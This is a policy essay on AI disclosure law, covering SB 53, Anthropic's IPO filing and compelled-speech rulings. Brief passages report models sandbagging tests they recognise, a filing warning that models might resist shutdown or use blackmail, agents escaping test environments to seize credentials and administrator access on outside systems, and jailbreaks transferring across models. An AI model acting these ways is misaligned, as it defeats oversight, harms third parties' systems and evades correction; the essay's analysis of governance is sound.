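Under SB 53, whether a developer must disclose depends first on the computing power used to train a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to starting with the model. They would regulate the firm, using a trigger such as spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

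Their first objection is that the computing power used in training has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improved when it had more time to work on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, yet almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

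The operations are also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the extra computing, and two states could decide differently. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose whichever method kept it below.

A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid these problems but create a worse one. Developers would have a reason not to look for such capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

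Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might hire a saboteur, or fail to guard an algorithm that would let a hostile state build its own powerful models. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Similarly, a bank's riskiness depends on how it runs its whole business, so American law often regulates the bank as a firm. The law approves drugs one by one because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

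Regulating the firm would also make it less important to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. A firm could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and file an extra report before a particularly risky decision.

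Bommasani and colleagues are wary of triggers based on general features of a firm, such as its number of employees. Small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a car manufacturer with 100,000 employees may only be experimenting with AI. They suggest using computing power as an easy first filter, but not as the only trigger. A trigger based on spending on AI research would avoid part of their criticism, because it would leave out the rest of the car manufacturer's business. It would still miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply.

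Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, and that they have no good answer for the rest. They are less worried that a developer would split its spending among several companies to stay under $1 billion, because courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks and few firms are at the frontier. But outsiders may find it hard to check spending when a developer publishes no accounts, whereas a data centre's operator may be able to confirm how much computing the developer used.

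SB 53 mixes the two approaches. The computing power used to train a model brings its developer under the law, but the framework and the summaries of internal use cover the whole firm's conduct. Like any revenue test, the law's $500 million threshold can miss a young firm that trains a very powerful model before it sells much. Such a firm would not have to publish a safety framework or report on internal use, and the state could not fine it. A test based on the firm's spending would cover it. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

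### Are AI developers like hedge funds?

Today's AI developers resemble the hedge funds of 1998 in that outsiders know little about what happens inside them, and their mistakes could hurt people who never dealt with them. Each of Long-Term Capital Management's lenders knew about its own loans to the fund but not the total. Similarly, an AI developer's customers and investors see its products and perhaps its accounts, but may not know what its unreleased models can do.

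The comparison is weaker on measurement. A hedge fund's leverage is a ratio of two sums of money, and it shows how large a fall in the fund's assets would wipe out its capital. An official can also add up what 50 funds owe. Bommasani and colleagues mention that American law scrutinizes banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely, and a bank's assets roughly indicate how much money is at stake. Nobody can work out from a count of 10^26 computing operations how serious a failure would have to be to kill people, and adding up several developers' operations doesn't measure the total danger.

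Hedge funds also endanger others mainly when they lose money, which gives their lenders a reason to watch them, whereas an AI developer could cause a disaster while it is profitable.

Before financial regulators had the reports, they could already make banks hold more capital or demand more collateral from hedge funds, and the Federal Reserve could buy bonds in a panic. The weakness of Form PF, the hedge funds' confidential report, was that officials could see a danger building up and still not use these powers. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable powers.

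Mehta tries to supply both the measurements and the tools. The proposal borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. These rules are partly "macro-prudential", meaning that regulators look for dangers building up across the whole system as well as in each bank. Under an AI equivalent, they would look for weaknesses that several developers share. If a trick for getting past one model's safeguards also works on its competitors' models, a problem that looks small to each developer may be large for the industry.

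Developers and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to expert groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would agree in advance on how to respond, such as by cutting a model off from a network. Developers would need stronger safeguards for riskier models, just as banks hold more capital against riskier loans. The system would cover models that developers use internally.

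The main measure of how much damage a model could do is

C × A × R

where C is the computing power used to train it. A is its autonomy and R its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Reach is the share of systems and users the model could affect if it went wrong. Suppose a developer used 10^26 operations to train a model, and its autonomy is 0.8. If its reach is 0.5, it scores 4 × 10^25. If the developer isolates the model until its reach is 0.05, the score falls by nine-tenths. Mehta would set a minimum value of R for very capable models, because a developer can connect an isolated model to other systems quickly.

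Another measure counts hours of expert testing and gives more weight to independent testers with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours with full access to a model count as 1,000, but the same hours with an ordinary user's access count as 200. The third measure is how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Poor scores would lead to more testing, independent audits or limits on how quickly the developer could deploy the model.

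The formula for damage can miss a rise in danger across the whole industry, because it measures autonomy against the most autonomous system in the industry so far, and reach against the most widely used model. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous with the same computing power, nobody's score would change. Mehta's early-warning index partly makes up for this by also tracking test results that do not depend on the formula, but some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

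Bank regulators can set and correct their risk weights using decades of records of which loans went bad. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the first AI weights would be largely guesses. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary trial for this reason, and because the two federal agencies that would run the American version have no power to make developers report incidents.

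## Can disclosure to investors cover the risks AI poses to everyone else?

An AI developer that sells shares to the public is subject to securities law as well as the new AI laws, so it has to describe the dangers of its technology to investors, who mainly want to know what they could lose. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its filing for what became the largest initial public offering on record. In the filing, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

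### What investors are entitled to know

Securities law requires companies to disclose material facts. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) to weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter to the company. A 1% chance of having to pay $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, so it counts for more than a 90% chance of a $100 million fine, which is an expected loss of $90 million.

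Harm to outsiders counts in this calculation only to the extent that it affects the company. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion, so paying for $1 billion of property damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe, would cost it less than 0.1% of its value. The incident could still be material if customers left or a government banned the model, but the disclosure would then focus on lost sales and mention the damage only as background.

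A prospectus must have a section describing the material factors that make the investment risky. SEC rules discourage including risks that any company faces. If the section runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary. Cooley's *Prospectus Summary*, a law firm's template, notes that the section always exceeds that length.

The penalties for getting a prospectus wrong are much larger than those in the AI laws. If a prospectus contains a materially false or misleading statement, investors who bought the shares can generally recover their losses, up to the offering price, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's investors paid $81.3 billion in the offering, so they could recover at most that amount, whereas California's fines stop at $1 million per violation. But securities law would give someone injured by a model no claim to any of that money.

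Companies respond to the threat of investor lawsuits by listing every danger their lawyers can think of, because an investor who was warned has a weaker case. A long list is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its products are. But the threat does encourage companies to be honest about what has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning only that outsiders might misuse its users' data. The shareholders said Facebook knew this had already happened.

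### Ninety-three pages of risk

Anthropic's IPO filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that criminals could use its models to build weapons, and that models could develop faster than its ability to make them safe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation.

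When Anthropic described a danger to other people, it usually went on to say how that danger could hurt the company. If its safety measures fell behind its models, it wrote, the result could be accidents, new regulation or a damaged reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business". It made the same point about its competitors' models, since an accident at another developer could turn the public against the whole industry. It also warned that a catastrophe might be too large for all the world's insurers to cover. The company might then have to pay for the damage itself, which is a risk to investors, and the victims would go uncompensated if it could not.

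The 93 pages cover catastrophe, but also the loss of key staff, the supply of chips from Taiwan and local opposition to data centres. In a close reading of the filing on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought the company was playing down the danger to sound as normal as possible.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he had compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of professional skills. He has an interest in promoting his own register, but one would expect this gap under the materiality test. If a doctor gets worse at reading scans because software does it, that is a problem for patients but hardly for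 the software company's shareholders.

Anthropic also gave no figure for safety spending in a September draft of its IPO filing, though it called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Earlier that month it had reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work during one sample week in July. One week's figure does not show whether the share is rising or falling. In the October filing, Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. But it did not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

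Anthropic had less freedom over its accounts. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that under SEC rules the June figures would have gone stale on November 13, so to list after that date the company had to add its third-quarter results. It added them on November 2 and also filled in a table of contractual obligations, totaling $895.4 billion, that it had left blank in every earlier version. No SEC rule specifically requires a figure for safety spending.

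### Other developers

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. Risk took up about 38 of the 277 main pages of its prospectus, or 14%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. The lower share does not mean that xAI's models are safer, because SpaceX also has to tell investors about rockets and satellites, and a danger that is material to a company that only makes AI may be much less material to a larger group. A developer could therefore disclose less after a merger even if its models had not changed. Google's and Meta's AI work likewise belongs to companies that earn most of their money from advertising.

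OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that it would wait because of growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reports that OpenAI now expects to list in 2027. A confidential filing lets SEC staff comment on a draft before the public sees it. OpenAI does not have to give the public a prospectus or quarterly accounts until it publishes its filing or passes the shareholder limits in section 12(g).

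### What the listing revealed

Anthropic told investors some things that the AI safety laws had not made it publish. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Revenue for those months was $33.24 billion, so these customers paid it roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them.

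The estimate shows how much revenue Anthropic stands to lose by enforcing its terms, which neither a safety framework nor a list of test results would show. Anthropic earns less if it catches rule-breakers sooner. It had to tell investors this because it affects future revenue, and the same fact helps a regulator or journalist see why a developer might be slow to act. The estimate does not measure dangerous use, because customers also break the terms in other ways, such as reselling access without permission.

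Anthropic also described how four of its models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were being tested in an outside firm's environment, which had an unintended internet connection. The exercises lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In one, an early model gained administrator access, collected login credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up and said it had found no evidence that the models deliberately evaded oversight.

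If that account is right, California probably did not require even a confidential report, because nobody had died or been injured and no model had deceived its developer. Securities law gave Anthropic other reasons to describe the incidents, since they could lead to lawsuits, new rules and slower releases. Such news could also come out without a listing, though. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that since July leading developers had been disclosing cases of AI agents exceeding their limits.

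Readers also learned that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. They learned too that in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information about the safety of the company's products. These are useful facts about how a developer behaves, and the public got them because they might affect profits. Anthropic could leave similar facts out of later reports if they were no longer material to investors.

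### The first day of trading

On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 for 980 million shares, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). That valued the company at about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available.

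An investor could believe every warning and still buy, so buying does not show that investors read the warnings and decided they were false.

Suppose an Anthropic share and a government bond each cost $83, and in ten years the share will be worth $200 and the bond $120 if there is no catastrophe. If there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone first, the expected values fall to $140 and $84, but the share is still worth two-thirds more than the bond. The chance of extinction cancels out of the comparison because neither investment pays anything if everyone dies. Mowshowitz likewise writes that in that case "the stock and the bond perform identically".

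The investor could also spend the $83 now. If many people expected to die within ten years, they would probably save less, and borrowers would have to offer them higher interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that interest rates are a better indicator of fears of extinction than the price of any one company. High rates would still be hard to interpret, because people would also save less if they expected AI to make them rich.

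A smaller disaster would leave markets working, but shareholders would still bear only part of the loss because they cannot lose more than they paid. A 2% chance that an accident will bankrupt Anthropic lowers the value of a share by roughly 2%, whether the accident would cost outsiders $2 trillion or $20 trillion. Nobody could detect an effect that small in a price that fell 13% between the first trade and the close.

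Anthropic's warnings might even have raised its share price. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself can probably do a lot of profitable work too, so an investor who takes the danger seriously may also expect higher profits. Nobody could measure a one-day fall in the price, as Hamilton did for the Toxics Release Inventory, because Anthropic's shares started trading almost two months after newspapers had reported the warnings.

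### Investors who own a bit of everything

A shareholder in one company gains when that company pushes its costs onto others, but a pension fund invested across the whole market may not, because some of those costs fall on other companies it owns shares in. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon used this to explain why large investors might press oil companies to cut emissions even at the expense of those companies' profits. In *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), Jeffrey Gordon argues that managers of index funds, which hold nearly every listed company, should concentrate on dangers to the whole market, such as climate change and financial crises, and leave the performance of individual firms to others.

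Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company. Each year, one of them, an AI developer, could spend $1 billion on a precaution that would prevent an average of $10 billion of harm to outsiders, including $4 billion to other listed companies. The precaution would cost the fund $10 million and save it $40 million, so the fund would want the developer to take it, but an investor who owned only the developer would not.

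But if only $500 million of the harm would fall on listed companies, the precaution would save the fund $5 million, half of what it would cost the fund. The fund would oppose it even though society would gain $9 billion. This is the more worrying case for AI, because the worst harms developers themselves warn of are deaths, and a death affects a portfolio only through the loss of a worker or customer. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so losses to everyone else would barely affect investors.

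Diversified owners may also want AI developers to go faster. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that AI companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by the time Anthropic filed. A fund that owns the chipmakers, the data centres and the businesses that hope to save on wages has a lot to lose from a slowdown. Gordon and Condon's argument gives such a fund a reason to weigh its gains from AI against the harm, but the fund may still favour speed.

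Even an investor who wanted more caution could not force it on Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders together hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote, and public shareholders can never have more than 49.9%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A separate trust with no financial stake in the company chooses four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This arrangement may stop impatient shareholders from compromising safety, but it also protects the founders from shareholders who think they are being reckless.

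Large investors could still sell their shares, refuse to lend or complain in public. Index funds cannot easily sell, because they have to hold what is in the index. They also face legal risks if they act together. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the three largest index fund managers, claiming that the managers had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production and raise prices. A joint campaign to slow AI development might attract a similar lawsuit.

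### Should AI incidents go to the SEC?

Strauss and O'Reilly, who also want the SEC to count shareholders more strictly, lead the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. The project proposes that AI developers report incidents to the SEC. This would not require a new system, because the SEC already collects and publishes companies' reports and punishes false ones, and shareholders can also sue.

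The closest existing model is the SEC's rule on cyberattacks. Since December 2023, a listed company has had to report a cyberattack publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay publication to protect national security or public safety. A similar rule for AI would inform the public much faster than California's yearly summary of incidents.

Disclosure to investors can miss risks to other people because it depends on whether an event is "material", meaning important to investors. When four models break into other people's systems and the direct cost is small, a trillion-dollar company could reasonably decide that the incident is not material. The mine safety rule avoids this problem because mine owners must report every finding of imminent danger, however little it affects their profits. If AI developers had to report a fixed list of events,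 such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, they would have less room to decide that a near miss was unimportant.

Congress ordered the mine safety rule. The SEC could not easily adopt a similar disclosure rule by itself, because courts have struck down its rules when they thought it had exceeded its powers. In 2024 it adopted a climate disclosure rule, which it justified as information for investors, but it suspended the rule after opponents sued and stopped defending it a year later. Commissioner Hester Peirce had titled her 2022 dissent from the original proposal *We Are Not the Securities and Environment Commission - At Least Not Yet*. Under Chairman Paul Atkins, the agency wants companies to disclose less.

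This strengthens the objection, which Moini accepts, that securities law is the wrong tool for AI safety. If Congress has to pass a law anyway, it could send the reports to an agency whose staff can judge whether a safeguard works. SEC staff know how to question a revenue figure, but few could tell whether a developer had tested a model properly. The law could also cover OpenAI without waiting for the company to go public, and keep confidential any details that would help an attacker.

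The objection is persuasive for reports about catastrophic dangers, but investor disclosure still has value. Investors need to know about incidents that threaten their money, and public statements that shareholders can sue over help check what a developer tells safety officials. A developer that told investors a safeguard was reliable and told California it had failed would be in serious trouble if the contradiction were discovered. The SEC reports would work best as a supplement to reports designed for public safety.

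Chakravorti suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for everyone who is not an investor. It would cover, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He builds on a duty Anthropic already has as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

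This duty is currently weak. The company does not have to publish the statement or let anyone check it unless its charter says so. Chakravorti writes that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts more than its results. Delaware could require companies with this duty to publish the statement, include figures and get an outside audit. That would apply to OpenAI while it is still private, because its main business is also a public benefit corporation, but not to Google or Meta, which are ordinary companies.

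## When do courts let governments compel a firm to disclose?

A law that makes AI developers report to the public as well as to investors has to survive challenges in court. Congress can give an agency new powers, as it did over hedge funds in 2010, but it cannot override the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, including the freedom not to speak.

In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not make children salute the flag. Companies have free-speech rights too, and the right to stay silent covers facts as well as opinions. Applied literally, these principles would put nearly every disclosure law in doubt. Courts avoid that result by giving less protection to commercial speech. This category centers on advertising, but judges disagree about what else it includes.

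### Three levels of review

| Review | Usual subject | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Factual, uncontroversial commercial statements | The duty reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict | Non-commercial speech | The interest is compelling and no less restrictive method would serve it |

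The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him partly for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline, reasoning that an advertiser loses little by having to add a plain fact.

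Ohio's purpose was to stop an advertisement from misleading people, and courts have since disagreed about whether other purposes qualify. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit decided that some do, and upheld a federal rule requiring meat labels to state the animal's country of origin.

The Supreme Court narrowed the lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The justices refused, by five votes to four, to apply the test because abortion is controversial and the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own.

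Unlicensed centres had to disclose a plain fact about themselves, that they had no licence. They also won, because California had not shown a real need for the notice and even a two-word billboard might have had to carry it in 13 languages. But the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Much of the argument over AI laws is about whether the disclosures they require fit that description.

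### Conflict minerals

The SEC's conflict minerals rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The National Association of Manufacturers sued the SEC over the rule, and in August 2015 a D.C. Circuit panel held, 2–1, that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment. The court had largely upheld the rest of the rule, as Arnold & Porter's *DC Circuit Reaffirms Its Decision on SEC’s Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015) explains. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and companies continued to file their reports without the statement.

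The majority and dissenting opinions in *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (Randolph and Srinivasan, 2015) show how much the rule's purpose mattered. The SEC had acknowledged that Congress's aim was humanitarian and that the expected benefits differed from those of its usual rules. Judge Randolph used this to distinguish the rule from ordinary securities disclosure. He limited the lenient test to advertising and point-of-sale labels, then found that the rule failed intermediate review too. The government had offered little more than a UN resolution and remarks by politicians and officials as evidence that the statement would reduce violence.

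Judge Srinivasan, dissenting, compared the statement to the many facts companies already have to disclose about their products. He also pointed out that the majority's reasoning would, oddly, give the same words lenient review on a package but stricter review in a yearly report. The GAO later found that the rule had not reduced violence, which makes the majority's doubts about its effectiveness look reasonable but doesn't settle whether the statement was a fact or an accusation.

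### Content moderation

A 2022 California law, AB 587, made large social media companies report twice a year to the state's attorney general, who was to publish the reports. The companies had to say whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with each. X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued.

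A trial judge applied the lenient test because companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). It applied strict review and found that the reports on these categories were probably unconstitutional. The judges explained, in a passage reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that a company reveals its opinion when it says whether a post about election fraud is misinformation, and that writing this opinion into a company policy does not make it commercial speech.

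The court left open whether the state could require companies to report the text of their terms and explain how they enforce them. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions on the disputed categories.

### Climate reports

The Ninth Circuit made a finer distinction on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which concerned two California laws. SB 253 requires companies to report their emissions and covers about 1,971 public and private companies, according to the court's estimate, as reported in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on how climate change threatens their business.

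The Ninth Circuit voted two to one to let California collect figures on companies' direct emissions and the emissions from energy they buy. The majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they were facts about a company's own operations that mattered to investors, lenders and insurers. It applied intermediate review and did not decide whether the lenient test was available. It also rejected the challengers' argument that the state should have limited the duty to public companies, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

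It helped California's case that the majority credited studies in which mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Research on the federal reporting programme found cuts of that size at individual sites, but Yang and colleagues found none for power companies as a whole. Under intermediate review, then, a dispute among economists over whether disclosure works can affect whether a disclosure rule is legal.

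SB 253 would also have required companies to report emissions from their suppliers and customers, starting in 2027. The majority applied strict review to this duty and blocked it. The judges thought such figures were too unreliable and too remote from investors' decisions. A supermarket knows how much diesel its own lorries burn, for example, but it may have to guess how much methane came from the cattle raised for its beef. The law's author, Scott Wiener, objected in California Political Review's *California is at the center of the corporate emissions fight* (2026) that companies could now contract out their emissions. If the supermarket hires a haulage firm, it no longer has to report the diesel.

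The judges also blocked SB 261. They distinguished past emissions, which a company can report as facts, from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

The ruling applies only while the lawsuit continues, and a trial judge must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the blocked part. The statute provides that it can (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked both laws completely. He argued that emissions figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

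### Training data

AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026, makes developers of publicly available generative AI publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including who owns the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. It applies to developers of any size. The summaries need not reveal much. Mondaq found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a specific dataset in theirs.

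xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague, and that consumers care how a model performs rather than what went into it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. His decision, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length, treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on medical data.

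Bernal thought the summaries might be factual and uncontroversial enough for the lenient test, but he applied intermediate review because the Supreme Court had rarely used the lenient test outside cases about misleading advertising. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win if it could show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required more than it needed to.

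xAI appealed. Dorothy Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on November 18 and cited recent rulings on climate and drug-price disclosure. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

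### Facts and forecasts in AI safety laws

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad victory for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The federal government could also challenge such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to contest state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information.

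Under *Sanchez*, a state has its strongest case when it requires a developer to disclose facts about its own work, such as the date on which a model broke into another company's network, or that a model gave usable instructions for a nerve agent in three of 200 attempts. It has a weaker case for requiring a statement such as "The model poses an acceptably low risk of mass casualties", which combines a prediction with a value judgement, like the statements SB 261 required.

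SB 53 requires both kinds of statement, because it covers a developer's safety framework as well as its test results. California could reply that each developer writes its own framework, and that deaths and property damage are less political categories than hate speech. The developer could reply that people disagree bitterly about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that the *X Corp.* judges did not treat a company policy as a mere fact.

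A legislature could reduce the legal danger by asking only for facts, but it would then miss a developer's own estimate of the risk, which may be the most useful thing the developer knows about a disaster that has never happened.

AI safety laws are also harder to defend because of their purpose. California's lawyers defended the climate laws in court as information for investors, Foley & Lardner reported, and that connection to investors helped make the emissions figures commercial speech. SB 53 exists mainly to protect people who are neither investors nor customers. It could still survive, because the *Sanchez* majority also accepted cutting emissions as a substantial interest. But the state's case would be stronger if it could show that the disclosed facts also matter to people who do business with the developer. This should be fairly easy for incidents, since a bank would want to know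 if a model it uses had broken into someone else's computers.

New York's law would come before a different appeals court, the Second Circuit. In 2001 that court applied the lenient test to a Vermont law requiring labels on light bulbs containing mercury, even though the law aimed to protect health and the environment rather than to correct misleading advertising.

### Reports that only officials see

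The free-speech objection is weaker when a firm reports confidentially to the government, because the firm doesn't have to say anything to the public. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment firm's challenge to a duty to report shareholdings to the SEC, partly because the agency was the only audience. SB 53's incident reports and summaries of internal use look similar, since they also go to the government rather than the public.

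Confidentiality is not a complete defence, however. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The case concerned freedom of association, which an AI incident report would seldom threaten. But California also lost partly because it had hardly used the names to investigate fraud and had accidentally put many of them online. An agency's AI reporting rule would likewise be harder to defend if the agency neither read the reports nor protected them.

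### Conscription or ordinary safety reporting?

Businesses that oppose these laws say that governments are forcing them to take part in a political argument. The Chamber of Commerce called the climate reports "ideological" and "judgment-laden", according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Its lawyers at Gibson Dunn described SB 261 as conscription into "state-sponsored climate advocacy". An AI developer that considers catastrophic risk science fiction could make the same complaint about having to write a framework for it every year.

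The complaint is somewhat persuasive when a state dictates the categories and asks for opinions, but much less so when it asks what happened. Opponents also suggest that governments could publish the information themselves. That might work for a factory's emissions, because officials can estimate them from its fuel use. But officials cannot estimate the result of a test that only the developer has run.

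Supporters fear that strict review would spread to ordinary safety reports. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label and points to long-standing duties to disclose drugs' side effects and defects in cars. Rashkovich's organisation filed a brief against xAI. The Knight Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, also sided with California, arguing that states should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

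*Sanchez* shows that judges can block compelled opinions without blocking compelled facts, so the supporters' fear may be exaggerated. But the fear has some basis, since Judge Bennett would have blocked the plain emissions figures too. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, a state might have to meet the strict test before it could make a developer publish even how many times its models had escaped a test environment.

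## Has disclosure made AI developers safer?

SB 53, California's disclosure law for AI developers, took effect in January 2026. During its first year, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from several developers' tests and got into other organisations' computers. The developers disclosed most of the known cases, and Anthropic found its own only because OpenAI had disclosed one. But the law apparently did not require any of these disclosures, and no public figures show whether such incidents have become rarer.

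### SB 53's first year

Several of the largest developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, so for them the law mostly made voluntary promises binding. Publication has not stopped developers from weakening those promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 may have encouraged this, because a developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework, but competition would have too.

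Much less is known about the confidential reports. Developers and members of the public can report incidents through a secure California state website, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the state's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported.

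In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. This was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" risk for cyberattacks. The framework called for extra safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

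OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had explained the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Its critics said that the wording was clear, and that if it wasn't, OpenAI should have changed it before the release.

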